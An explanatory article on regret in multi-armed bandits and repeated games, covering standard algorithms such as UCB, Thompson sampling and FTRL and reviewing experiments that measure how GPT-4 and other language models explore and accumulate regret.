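# Regret and exploration of large language model agents in bandits and repeated games

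## Bandits, repeated games and the measurement of regret

In repeated decisions, regret is how much less reward an agent earns than if it had always made the single choice that was best in hindsight. Statisticians and computer scientists have long used it to judge learning algorithms. Since 2024, researchers have applied it to large language models by having them choose repeatedly among a few options and showing them the results. Most of this work uses multi-armed bandits or repeated games. In a multi-armed bandit, the agent faces options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward from the one it chose. In a repeated game, the reward also depends on what other players do. A common finding is that models settle too early on an option that merely looked good. How much this matters depends on the details of the setting and on how well standard algorithms perform in it.

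### The stochastic bandit

Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of machines that look the same but pay differently. The problem goes back to a 1933 paper by William R. Thompson, and its first intended use was in medicine. There, each treatment is an arm and each patient is a round, and a trial does harm if it gives too many patients a poor drug while researchers learn which treatment is better.

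Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes the basic bandit problem, which has K arms and a horizon of T rounds. Each arm a has a fixed mean reward μ(a), unknown to the agent. In every round the agent picks one arm and receives a random reward between 0 and 1 from that arm's distribution, independent of all earlier draws. Often the reward is either 0 or 1, and the mean is then the probability of a 1. The gap of an arm is μ⋆ − μ(a), where μ⋆ is the highest mean. It is the average reward lost each time the agent picks that arm instead of the best one.

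If the agent picks arm aₜ in round t, its regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T·μ⋆ − Σₜ μ(aₜ).

Regret compares the agent with a player who knew the best arm from the start and always chose it. The formula uses the arms' mean rewards, not the rewards actually received, so for a given sequence of choices, regret is the same whether the rewards were lucky or unlucky. But luck still affects which arms the agent chooses, so theorists usually bound the expected regret, the average of R(T) over the possible sequences of rewards.

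The most important property of regret is how it grows with the number of rounds, T. An agent that always chooses an arm with a gap of 0.2 adds 0.2 to its regret every round, so its regret grows linearly. If regret grows more slowly than T, it is sublinear, and the average regret per round tends to zero. To achieve sublinear regret, an agent has to explore, choosing arms to gain information, and also exploit, choosing the arm that looks best on the information it already has. It can seldom do both in the same round.

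### How the greedy rule locks in

The greedy rule always picks the arm with the best average reward so far, usually after one trial of each. Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4, and otherwise give 0. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the good arm gives 0 on its trial and the bad arm gives 1. The good arm's average is then 0, while the bad arm's average stays above 0 however many failures follow, so greedy never returns to the good arm. Each later round loses 0.2 in expected reward. Across all possible outcomes of the two trials, the expected loss is therefore at least 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032 per round however long play continues, or about 32 over a thousand rounds.

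The true figure is higher, because other openings can also lead to lock-in. Both arms pay 0 on their trials in 24% of cases. If greedy breaks ties at random, it then picks arms at random until one pays. The bad arm pays first with probability 0.4, which leaves the good arm stuck at an average of 0. The chance of lock-in is therefore at least 0.256, and the expected loss is at least 0.051 per round.

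The greedy algorithm can abandon the best arm even if it starts with several trials of each arm. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, cite a theorem that with n initial trials of each arm, the probability of this failure falls no faster than 1/√n, up to a constant. A hundred times as many trials may cut the risk only tenfold. They look mainly for suffix failures in language models. A suffix failure is a run in which the agent never picks the best arm again after a given round.

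### Rules that keep exploring

The crudest fix is epsilon-greedy. With a small probability ε the agent picks an arm at random, and otherwise it follows the greedy rule. In the two-armed example, it picks the good arm in at least a fraction ε/2 of rounds, so the good arm's average eventually recovers. But a constant ε also makes regret grow linearly. At ε = 0.1, the agent keeps picking the bad arm at random in 5% of rounds, which adds an average of 0.01 to regret per round. Making ε smaller for longer horizons solves this problem. Foster and Rakhlin's *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that with ε proportional to T^(−1/3), regret grows no faster than about T^(2/3), which is sublinear. The rule is still wasteful because it explores a hopeless arm as often as a promising one.

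UCB, short for upper confidence bound, directs exploration to the arms about which the agent knows least. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave the standard form. After one trial of each arm, the agent picks in round t the arm with the highest index

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has picked that arm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the agent tries an arm and slowly grows while the agent leaves it alone.

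The opening that traps greedy illustrates the effect. The good arm has given 0 once and the bad arm has given 1 once, so UCB also continues with the bad arm. Suppose the bad arm gives 1 every time. By round 7 the agent has picked it five times, and its index is 1 + √(2 ln 7 / 5), about 1.88. The good arm, with an average of 0 from one trial, has an index of √(2 ln 7), about 1.97, so UCB returns to it. If the bad arm sometimes gives 0, UCB can return sooner.

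Thompson sampling gets a similar effect from randomness. The agent starts with a prior distribution for each arm's mean, commonly uniform from 0 to 1, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each reward. In every round it draws one value for each arm from the current distributions and picks the arm with the highest draw. With uniform priors, after the same bad opening, the good arm has a 1/6 chance of getting the higher draw, so the agent will probably pick the bad arm next but may still try the good one.

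For both UCB and Thompson sampling, expected regret grows no faster than about √(KT log T) on any bandit of this kind. This is close to optimal, because every algorithm has regret of order √(KT) on some bandit. On one particular bandit with clear gaps between the best arm and the others, regret grows only logarithmically in T. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* recounts Lai and Robbins's earlier proof that it must grow at least that fast. If the arms' means are drawn from the prior that Thompson sampling uses, its regret averaged over such bandits is at most √(KT log K).

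These guarantees concern long runs, but experiments with language models are short. Cesa-Bianchi's lecture slides, *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, give the regret bound for UCB as (8K/Δ) ln T + 5K, where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next. For the two-armed example at T = 1,000, the bound is about 563, although an agent that picked the bad arm every time would have a regret of only 200. In this form, the bound exceeds the worst possible regret until roughly round 3,300. UCB does far better in practice than its bound, so researchers run the algorithm alongside the language model instead of comparing the model with the bound. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also adjust the algorithm, using the bonus √(1/n), which tends to do well in practice but lacks the growing logarithm on which the proof depends.

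### Losses that follow no fixed distribution

The stochastic bandit assumes that each arm's mean reward stays fixed, but prices move and opponents adapt. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) drops every statistical assumption about the rewards. A large body of theory called online learning now covers such problems. It usually counts losses instead of rewards, which only changes the sign.

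Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, use this version for language models. In round t the agent commits to a probability πₜ(a) for each option a. The environment then assigns a loss ℓₜ(a) to each option, and may do so with the agent's probabilities in view. Regret is the agent's expected total loss minus the total loss of the best single option:

Regret = Σₜ Σₐ πₜ(a) ℓₜ(a) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a).

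An algorithm is no-regret if its regret grows sublinearly for every sequence of bounded losses. UCB is no-regret only in the narrower class of stochastic bandits, and its guarantee fails when the arms' means can change arbitrarily.

Low regret against the best fixed option indicates good performance only if some fixed option does well, which may not be the case when the environment changes. Suppose option A has a loss of 0 per round in the first half of T rounds and 1 per round in the second half, while option B has the reverse. Either option, held throughout, has a total loss of T/2. An agent that switches from A to B at the midpoint has no loss, so its regret is −T/2. An agent that tosses a fair coin every round has an expected loss of T/2 and therefore zero expected regret, although it has learned nothing. Dynamic regret, a stricter measure, compares the agent with the best option in each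 round, which gives the coin-tossing agent an expected regret of T/2.

What the agent observes also varies. Under bandit feedback it learns only the loss of the option it picked, while under full-information feedback it learns the loss of every option. Slivkins's examples are a news site, which learns only whether a reader clicked the headline it displayed, and an investor, who buys one stock but can see the day's price change for all of them. Some cases fall in between. For example, a shop that makes a sale at one price can infer that the customer would also have bought at any lower price.

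Full-information feedback removes the need to explore. If the greedy algorithm received both arms' rewards in the two-armed example, both averages would approach their true values and the lock-in would disappear. Foster and Rakhlin use a similar example to show that the failure comes from missing feedback rather than from making choices in sequence. Good results with full-information feedback are therefore evidence about how a language model uses its history, but not evidence that it explores.

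When losses are arbitrary, the counterpart of the greedy algorithm is follow-the-leader, which picks the option with the smallest total loss so far. It does well when losses come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary can make its regret grow linearly by predicting its next choice and assigning that choice a high loss. Algorithms can avoid this by changing their choices more gradually or making them less predictable.

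Follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) does this by adding a penalty for concentrating on one option. The agent chooses the probabilities that minimize expected loss on the past record plus the penalty. When the penalty is based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, the solution is known as exponential weights, and the probability of option a is proportional to exp(−η L(a)), where L(a) is its total loss so far and η is a learning rate. For losses between 0 and 1 and a suitable η, regret is at most √(T ln K / 2) on every sequence. With two options, this bound is 5.9 after 100 rounds and 59 after 10,000, so it grows only tenfold when the run is a hundred times longer. With η set for 100 rounds, an option with a total loss of 3 gets a probability of about 0.62 when the other option's total is 5, whereas follow-the-leader would give it a probability of 1.

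Follow-the-perturbed-leader (FTPL) adds random noise to each option's total loss and picks the option with the smallest sum. It therefore switches often among options whose total losses are close to the smallest, and rarely picks one whose total loss is much larger. With noise of the right size, FTPL is also a no-regret algorithm.

Both rules need the losses of all options. Under bandit feedback, Exp3 estimates these losses. It divides the loss it observes by the probability with which it chose that option, and records 0 for every other option. For example, it records a loss of 0.5 on an option chosen with probability 0.25 as 2. Each estimate is far off, but the estimates are right on average, and exponential weights applied to them have expected regret of order √(KT log K). This bound is larger than the full-information bound by a factor of √K because the algorithm sees only one loss per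 round.

### A repeated game from one player's side

From one player's point of view, a repeated game is a problem of this kind. Suppose a player earns 1 for matching the opponent's coin and 0 otherwise. If the opponent shows heads with probability 0.7 in some round, heads is worth 0.7 to the player in that round and tails is worth 0.3. The opponent may change this probability in the next round, which would change both values. In general, the loss of an action in round t is minus its expected payoff against the strategies the other players use in that round. The player can run FTRL or any other rule on these losses without knowing the payoff table or that an opponent exists.

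If every player has sublinear regret, the long-run record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others kept playing as before.

Regret has a weakness in games because it holds the opponent's moves fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and defecting against a cooperator pays 5. Two players who cooperate in all T rounds earn 3T each. Constant defection against the same moves would have earned 5T, so each player has a regret of 2T, which grows linearly with T, even though a real opponent would have responded by defecting too. Two players who always defect have no regret but earn only T each.

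Regret interests decision theorists because an observer can compute it from an agent's choices and payoffs without knowing what the agent believed, and because, as Park and colleagues note, theorists have proposed no-regret learning as a model of rational play. Regret is a different standard from coherence. An agent is coherent if one set of beliefs and one utility function can explain all of its choices as maximizing expected utility.

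### How a language model plays

A language model takes in and returns text, so an experimenter has to turn the bandit into a written exchange. In the main design of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the opening instructions describe a room with five coloured buttons, each with a fixed but unknown chance of giving a reward. They also state the number of rounds and the goal of maximizing total reward, and require the model to answer with one colour between two tags. A second message contains the history so far and a request for the next choice. A program finds the colour between the tags, draws a reward for that button, adds the result to the history and sends a new prompt, repeating this until the final round.

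The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during these rounds. So it has to work out what it can about the buttons anew in each round, using only the text it is given, an ability researchers call in-context learning.

Small decisions about the text can therefore matter a good deal. The history may be a raw list of every past choice and reward, or a summary table with each arm's count and average reward. The summary is already a scaffold, meaning something outside the model that helps it choose, because a program has done the arithmetic. The experimenter may let the model reason in writing before it answers or require an immediate answer. The model may name one option, or it may give a probability for each, from which a program then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's output is. At zero, the output is meant to be deterministic, so any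 exploration has to come from how the model responds to the history.

For full-information problems and games, Park and colleagues put the losses or payoffs of all options from every past round into the prompt and ask the model for a probability for each option. In games, each model sees its own past payoffs but never the payoff table. They tell the model to use the history but do not explain how, and they do not ask it to minimize regret.

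Even a small experiment of this kind, with twenty runs of 100 rounds, takes 2,000 queries for each wording of the prompt. If the prompt includes the raw history, each query is longer than the last, so the total text the model processes in a run grows roughly with the square of the horizon. Short runs are also noisy. Over 100 rounds with arms that give a reward with probability 0.6 or 0.4, luck alone gives the total reward a standard deviation of about 5 points, while the worst possible regret is 20. An experimenter who knows the true means can compute regret from the choices, which removes the luck in the rewards but not the luck that decides which arm looks good early on. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found total reward too noisy at this scale to separate good explorers from bad ones, so they examined the pattern of choices instead.

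## GPT-4 on a five-armed bandit

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues published an experiment testing whether language models with no special training explore when the prompt contains the whole problem and its history. The models date from 2023 and are now several generations old, but several later experiments on exploration build on this one. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a way to improve exploration without training, uses the same kind of bandit and counts suffix failures. *When Greedy Wins* (2025), a study of models trained on bandits, also counts them.

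### Two bandits and 32 prompts

Every reward in these experiments is 0 or 1. In the main bandit, called the hard instance, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other four do so with probability 0.4, a gap of 0.2. The easy instance has four arms, one with probability 0.75 and three with probability 0.25, a gap of 0.5.

The hard instance is difficult to solve in 100 rounds. An agent that split the rounds equally among the five arms would have twenty results for each, and in roughly a third of cases at least one bad arm would still have an average reward as high as the good arm's or higher. On the easy instance this would almost never happen.

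The researchers varied the prompt in five ways, with two options for each:

- They cast the model as someone pressing buttons, or as a recommendation engine choosing advertisements for visitors to a web page.
- They described the task neutrally, or added a hint that it calls for exploration. In the button prompts the hint is slight: the instructions open with the words "You are a bandit algorithm". The advertisement prompts spell out that a good strategy balances exploration and exploitation.
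- They supplied the raw history or the summarized history.
- They asked for one arm, or for a probability for each arm.
- They asked for an immediate answer, or let the model reason in writing first, which researchers call chain-of-thought.

This makes 32 designs. The basic prompt uses the buttons, the neutral description and the raw history, and asks for one arm without reasoning. There was some reason to expect each change to this prompt to help. Recommendation systems often use bandit algorithms, so the advertisements might prompt the model to use what it had learned about those algorithms. With a summary, the model has less arithmetic to do. A model that can work out good probabilities may still be bad at sampling from them, so a program can do the sampling instead.

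For prompts that asked for one arm, the researchers also ran the model at temperatures of 0 and 1, for a total of 48 settings per model. GPT-4 often skipped the written reasoning when only the opening instructions requested it, so the researchers added a variant called reinforced chain-of-thought, which repeats the request at the end of every message.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 in all 48 settings, with 20 runs of each. A compressed version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters did so poorly that they limited it to the hard instance, with 32 settings and 10 runs of each. GPT-4 cost about ten times as much as GPT-3.5 and was much slower, so they chose ten settings for it on the hard instance with buttons, with ten runs of each. On the easy instance and with advertisements, GPT-4 got only three runs per setting. The main runs lasted 100 rounds. The experiments took about 200,000 queries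 to GPT-3.5 and 50,000 to GPT-4. The standard algorithms cost almost nothing to run, and each got 1,000 runs.

### Why total reward misled

Krishnamurthy and colleagues rescaled rewards so that always picking a bad arm has an expected score of 0 and always picking the best arm has an expected score of 1. On the hard instance, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a median score of 0.63 after 100 rounds, compared with 0.55 for UCB and 0.47 for Thompson sampling. But in five of its ten runs, GPT-4 never picked the best arm in the second half. This happened in 1% of Thompson sampling runs.

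Both results can hold because exploration lowers reward early and raises it later. An agent that immediately settled on one arm, and happened to choose the best arm in half of its runs, would have no regret in those runs and lose 0.2 per round in the others, so its average regret after 100 rounds would be 10. Thompson sampling's score of 0.47 corresponds to a regret of about 10.6, so the two perform about equally over 100 rounds. After 200 rounds, the agent's regret would be 20, while Thompson sampling, whose score has risen to 0.59, has a regret of about 16. After 500 rounds, the agent's regret would be 50 and still growing by 0.1 per round.

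It would cost too much to run the experiments long enough to identify such an agent from its rewards alone, so the researchers relied on its choices. Their main diagnostic is the suffix-failure frequency, the share of runs in which the agent never picks the best arm from round t to the end. They usually set t at the halfway point. As with the greedy rule's lock-in, an agent that fails this way is unlikely to recover with more rounds.

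Suffix failures go together with a bimodal distribution across runs, in which the number of times the agent picks the best arm clusters near zero or near the maximum. The average is therefore far from the count in almost every run, and the median falls in whichever cluster has more runs, even if the difference is only one or two. UCB and Thompson sampling produce a single cluster because nearly all of their runs move towards the best arm.

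An agent can have a low rate of suffix failure without learning. One that picked among five arms at random would miss the best arm for 50 rounds in only about one of 70,000 runs, although its expected score would be only 0.2. The second diagnostic is designed to detect such agents. In each run, the researchers find the arm that the agent chose least and take its share of the rounds. They average this share over runs and multiply it by the number of arms, so that a value of 1 means perfectly even choices. A good algorithm's value falls over time as it drops the bad arms. An agent whose value stays high is still spreading its choices evenly and making little use of what it has found, which the researchers call a uniform-like failure.

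Epsilon-greedy trades one failure for the other as ε rises. It has many suffix failures when ε is near 0 and chooses the arms almost equally often when ε is near 1. A good agent has to score low on both diagnostics, as UCB and Thompson sampling do.

### Ten prompts over 100 rounds

The table gives Krishnamurthy and colleagues' results for GPT-4 on the hard instance with buttons. The temperature is 0 unless stated otherwise. "Greedy rounds" are those in which the agent picked an arm with the highest average reward so far.

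| Algorithm or GPT-4 prompt | Median reward (scaled) | Suffix failures, second half | Least-chosen arm (1 = even) | Greedy rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| Basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| Basic, temperature 1 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.04 | 46% |
| Basic, probabilities as answer | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
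| Basic with reasoning | 0.35 | 50% | 0.09 | 78% |
| Basic with summary | 0.60 | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
| Basic with hint | 0.45 | 70% | 0.05 | 59% |
| Hint, summary and reasoning | 0.68 | 30% | 0.09 | 93% |
| The same, temperature 1 | 0.28 | 20% | 0.19 | 88% |
| The same, probabilities as answer | 0.37 | 0% | 0.49 | 49% |
| Hint, summary and reinforced reasoning | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

Seven of the ten prompts led to suffix failures in 20% to 70% of runs. Adding only a summary, only a hint or only written reasoning to the basic prompt did not reduce them. Raising the temperature did little for the basic prompt either, and four runs in ten still failed.

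The other two models did worse. Across all three models, 45 of the 50 combinations of model and setting tested on this bandit with buttons had suffix failures in at least 15% of runs. Llama 2 failed in half to all of its runs, depending on the setting. GPT-3.5 avoided suffix failures in two settings, both with raw history at temperature 1, but in those settings it spread its choices more evenly than either algorithm.

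To check whether the failures would last, the researchers ran GPT-4 with the basic prompt twenty times, for 500 rounds each. More than 60% of these runs ended in suffix failure, and in those the model had picked the best arm only a few times. GPT-4's rewards also fell well behind those of UCB and Thompson sampling, which supports using suffix failures as an early warning.

Asking GPT-4 for probabilities removed the suffix failures but made it explore too much, giving poor arms a substantial probability long after the results showed they were worse. The value for the least-chosen arm was 0.41 with the basic prompt changed in this way and 0.49 with hint, summary and reasoning, against 0.28 for Thompson sampling. In twenty 200-round runs of each of two such prompts, GPT-4's values did not fall as the rounds went on, while the algorithms' did, and its rewards were clearly lower.

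Asking for probabilities made GPT-4 spread its choices too evenly across buttons, but it made both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 rigid when the arms were advertisements. When GPT-4 gave probabilities for advertisements, two of its three runs ended in suffix failure, at least one advertisement was never chosen, and every choice was greedy. GPT-3.5 behaved in much the same way. Eight advertisement prompts that asked GPT-3.5 for probabilities produced identical statistics over 20 runs each, as one would expect if it put all the probability on the same advertisement regardless of the prompt.

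### The prompt that worked

The last row of the table shows the study's only success. GPT-4 ran at temperature 0 with the hint, the summarized history and the repeated request to reason in writing. None of the ten runs ended in suffix failure, and the median reward equalled that of Thompson sampling. The repeated request was one sentence at the end of each message, "Let's think step by step to make sure we make a good choice". Without it, the otherwise identical prompt had three failures in ten runs, and 93% of rounds were greedy. The sentence mattered because GPT-4 often did not reason in writing without it.

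Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this prompt further in forty runs of 200 rounds each and compared it with a version that gave the raw history instead of the summary. Suffix failures occurred in 3% of runs with the summary and in 12% with the raw history. The researchers conclude that the summary is necessary for reliable exploration.

However, each prompt had only forty runs, so these percentages correspond to one failure and five failures. If both prompts had the same true failure rate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five. The comparison therefore suggests, but does not establish, that the summary helps.

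The successful prompt nevertheless had the lowest median reward of the three. It scored 0.54 at 200 rounds, compared with 0.65 for the raw-history version and 0.60 for the greedy rule, despite the greedy rule's suffix failures in 47% of its runs. The evidence for the prompt's success comes from the individual runs. With the summary, GPT-4 switched arms often, and in almost every run the share of rounds it gave to the best arm rose gradually, much as with Thompson sampling. With the raw history, most runs resembled UCB, which finds the best arm faster, but in a few the best arm's share dropped to zero and stayed there.

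The researchers expected the summary version to overtake the other in average reward at some longer horizon if those trends continued, but they did not test this. At 200 rounds, the successful prompt did worse than the standard methods. Its regret on the median run was about 18, compared with 16 for Thompson sampling and 12 for UCB.

### Too greedy or too uniform

Greedy behavior could explain GPT-4's suffix failures, and this explanation fits the easy instance. With most prompts, GPT-4 picked the arm with the best average in more than 90% of rounds. It did well because a little exploration is enough when the gap between the best arm and the others is wide. The greedy rule also did well there, with a median score of 0.92, higher than both UCB and Thompson sampling.

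On the hard instance with the basic prompt, GPT-4 made a greedy choice in only 52% of rounds, less often than Thompson sampling, yet it still abandoned the best arm in half of its runs. It would stay with one arm for long stretches, often an arm that did not have the best average. Part of the problem was probably that GPT-4 had trouble reading the raw history. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that GPT-4 often could not identify the best average in such a history, whereas GPT-5-mini always could. When the prompt supplied the averages but allowed no reasoning, GPT-4 made greedy choices in 99% of rounds and failed in six of ten runs. The failure rates were thus similar, but with the basic prompt GPT-4 held on to arms for no good statistical reason, while with the averages supplied it trusted early averages too much.

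Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by looking at single decisions. They gave GPT-3.5 a history of 30 rounds and asked for the next choice, using 50 histories each from random choices, UCB and Thompson sampling. For each source, they recorded how often the model picked the arm with the best average and how often it picked the arm with the fewest trials. For comparison, they also had UCB and Thompson sampling choose the next arm from the same histories.

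The algorithms' answers varied so much with the source of the histories that they were a poor basis for comparison. UCB picked the least-tried arm 46% of the time after random histories, but only 9% of the time after histories that UCB had produced. In a random history, an arm can have few trials by chance, and UCB's bonus then favours it, whereas an arm with few trials in UCB's own history has usually done badly.

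Because the algorithms varied so widely, only two of the four prompts stood out. With a summary and no reasoning, GPT-3.5 chose greedily 82% to 94% of the time, which looks too greedy. With a hint and the raw history, it did so only about 20% of the time and often chose the least-tried arm, which looks too uniform. The researchers judged the basic prompt, both alone and with reasoning, to be within a reasonable range of the algorithms. That is generous for the basic prompt alone, which led to greedy choices 34% to 50% of the time, compared with 53% to 84% for the algorithms. These two prompts had suffix failures in 50% and 80% of full runs.

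Single decisions are also a weak test because UCB differs from an agent that has locked in by occasionally returning to a neglected arm, and a sample of single decisions would include few such returns. In full runs of 100 rounds on the hard instance, UCB chose its least-used arm in fewer than four rounds. Fifty isolated decisions would therefore contain about two returns, too few to tell whether an agent makes them at the right times or hardly at all. Lock-in also reinforces itself, because each choice becomes part of the history that shapes the next, and an experimenter who supplies the history removes this feedback.

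### How much the experiment supports

Ten runs per prompt are enough to support the main finding. If GPT-4 with the basic prompt had UCB's true failure rate of 2%, five or more failures in ten runs would occur less than once in a million experiments. But ten runs are too few to rank the prompts. Five failures in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%, so the differences between the failing prompts in the table may well be noise. Zero failures in ten are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, so the forty longer runs of the successful prompt are stronger evidence than the original ten.

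All of the bandits also have one good arm and several equally bad ones, and failures become less common as the gap between them widens. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wu and colleagues, in which GPT-4 quickly found the better of two arms with a gap of 0.6. They regard that bandit as too easy to show much about exploration, and their own data support this. On their easy instance with buttons, GPT-4 had no suffix failures under any prompt, but each prompt had only three runs. The greedy rule, which fails there 19% of the time, has a better than even chance of completing three runs without a failure.

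The success was tested in fewer settings than the failures. The tables include no GPT-4 runs of the successful prompt with advertisements or on the easy instance. The combination of hint, summary and reasoning failed badly on the two other models. At temperature 0, GPT-3.5 had suffix failures in 85% of runs and Llama 2 in all of them. Their prompts lacked the repeated request to reason, but these models did not need it to reason, so its absence does not explain the difference.

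Krishnamurthy and colleagues offer two interpretations of the single success. The favourable one is that GPT-4 could already explore, and the right prompt brought this out. The other is that GPT-4 needed a program to turn the history into counts and averages, and such help may not be available in harder problems. In a contextual bandit, for example, the best arm depends on features of each round, such as who is visiting the web page. An agent may see each pairing of visitor and advertisement only once or twice, so a table of averages would be hardly shorter than the history. Someone would have to choose a statistical model to summarize the history, and much of the system's intelligence would then be outside the language model.

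These interpretations are compatible. GPT-4 contributed something, since it chose sensibly from a good summary and the greedy rule fails to do so with the same numbers. But the result is little evidence of how GPT-4 would choose without a prepared summary.

GPT-4 can also succeed on the same hard instance when the history is prepared in a different way from the table of averages. By Krishnamurthy and colleagues' account, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o a history with each loss divided by the probability of the choice that produced it, as Exp3 does. They also asked the models to reason in writing and answer with probabilities. Over 100 rounds, both models earned high rewards, had no suffix failures and cut back on the poor arms. When Park and colleagues left out the division, GPT-4 spread its choices more evenly and GPT-4o began to have suffix failures. This weakens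 the idea that asking for probabilities is itself harmful and strengthens the case that these models depended on having the history processed for them. Later experiments with BanditBench, a set of bandit tasks for language models, vary that help more systematically.

At least some newer models still lock in early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 delegate arithmetic questions over 50 rounds to either of two helpers, which were right 60% and 50% of the time. GPT-5 could see each helper's record, but it usually settled on one within a few rounds, often the worse one.

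## Regret with full feedback: GPT-4 in changing environments and matrix games

In the five-armed bandit, GPT-4 could have failed because it explored poorly or because it used the history poorly. Full-information feedback removes the need to explore, so it tests only how a model uses the history. Park and colleagues tested language models mainly in this setting, with losses that change over time and in repeated games. GPT-4's regret was low in most of their tests, but it grew at least linearly on two loss sequences they designed to be harder.

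### The task and the losses

Most runs lasted 25 rounds, with two options and losses between 0 and 10. The main models were GPT-4 and its successors GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, released in 2023 and 2024. The experiments also included GPT-3.5 Turbo and two openly available models, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-70B.

The full prompt appears in the *Supplementary Materials for “Do LLM Agents Have Regret?”* (2025). It presents the losses as rewards and asks the model to maximize its total expected reward, without mentioning regret. It states that rewards may differ from round to round and that the model's choices do not affect them. If the agent's choices do not affect the losses, the best option's total is the same whatever the agent does, so maximizing reward also minimizes regret.

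Park and colleagues generated four kinds of losses:

- **Uniform:** each option's loss is a random draw from a range between 0 and 10.
- **Gaussian:** each option's loss varies around a randomly chosen mean with a standard deviation of 1, cut off at 0 and 10.
- **Linear trend:** each option's loss moves in a straight line from a random starting value to a random final value.
- **Sine trend:** each option's loss rises and falls as 5(1 + sin(at + b)), with random a and b.

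For comparison, the researchers ran tuned versions of FTRL with an entropy penalty and FTPL with normally distributed noise. GPT-4's regret changed little when they removed the worked example from the prompt, left out the number of rounds, or added advice to explore early and behave greedily later.

### Two tests for sublinear growth

Whether regret is sublinear depends on how it grows as the number of rounds increases without limit, but an experiment can only run for finitely many rounds. Park and colleagues knew of no established way to judge sublinearity from a finite run, so they devised two tests.

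The trend test uses the average regret per round, R(t)/t, which tends to zero if regret is sublinear. The researchers count how often this average falls from one round to the next. A run of 25 rounds has 24 steps. If a rise and a fall were equally likely at each step, 17 or more falls would occur with probability 0.032, and 19 or more with probability 0.0033. The researchers treat a low probability as evidence of sublinear regret.

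The regression test fits R(t) = C·t^β by regressing the logarithm of regret on the logarithm of t. A β of 1 means linear growth, and 0.5 means growth proportional to the square root of t, the rate that FTRL guarantees. Doubling the number of rounds multiplies regret by 1.8 if β is 0.85 and by 1.5 if β is 0.6. Negative regret has no logarithm, so the researchers use −10 in place of the logarithm.

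The table gives the fitted exponents that Park and colleagues report. The middle column covers 100 rounds for uniform and Gaussian losses and 200 rounds for the two trends.

| Losses | GPT-4, 25 rounds | GPT-4o, 100 or 200 rounds | GPT-4o, 500 rounds | FTRL, 500 rounds | FTPL, 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Gaussian | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
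| Linear trend | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Sine trend | 0.35 | −2.53 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

GPT-4 also passed the trend test on all four kinds of losses, and its regret was sometimes lower than that of FTRL and FTPL. The other models did worse over 25 rounds. GPT-3.5 Turbo had exponents from 0.72 to 0.95 and Llama-3-70B from 0.89 to 0.99. Mixtral-8x7B passed the trend test only on Gaussian losses. The exponent of −2.53 is an artifact of entering −10 for negative regret, which pulls the fitted line steeply down if regret dips below zero late in the run.

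At 500 rounds, GPT-4o's exponents were higher than those of both algorithms on all four kinds of losses, and much higher on uniform losses. The longer runs also used a different prompt, in which the researchers replaced the raw history with each option's total loss so far to save text. The higher exponents could therefore come from the longer horizon, the less detailed history, or both.

Park and colleagues also measured dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best option in each round. When losses drifted gradually over 25 rounds, GPT-4's dynamic regret averaged 12.6, compared with 36.6 for a version of FTRL that restarts periodically to forget old losses. When the losses flipped abruptly three times, GPT-4 averaged 30.0 and FTRL 36.5, but the spreads across runs were about 20 and 28, so GPT-4 had no clear advantage.

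### What the tests can miss

An agent with linear regret can pass both tests. Suppose one option always has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 10. An agent picks the worse option in round 1, then picks it with 10% probability in every later round. It loses 10 in the first round and an expected 1 in each round after that, so its expected regret after t rounds is t + 9. But its average regret per round is 1 + 9/t, which falls every round. After 25 rounds, the trend test gives a p-value of about 0.00000006. The fitted exponent is 0.42 over 25 rounds, lower than GPT-4's on uniform losses. Over 500 rounds it is 0.85, the same as GPT-4o's.

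This means only that the tests could not rule out linear regret for GPT-4o, not that its regret was linear. The behavior in the example is also realistic. Park and colleagues reproduce an explanation in which GPT-4 wrote that one option had beaten the other by about 3.5 points in each of five rounds. It still gave the worse option a probability of 20%, to avoid becoming predictable to an opponent. The researchers count this randomization in GPT-4's favor because no-regret algorithms also randomize. However, those algorithms reduce the probability of an option that keeps doing worse. An agent that held it at 20% would keep losing 0.7 points per round on average.

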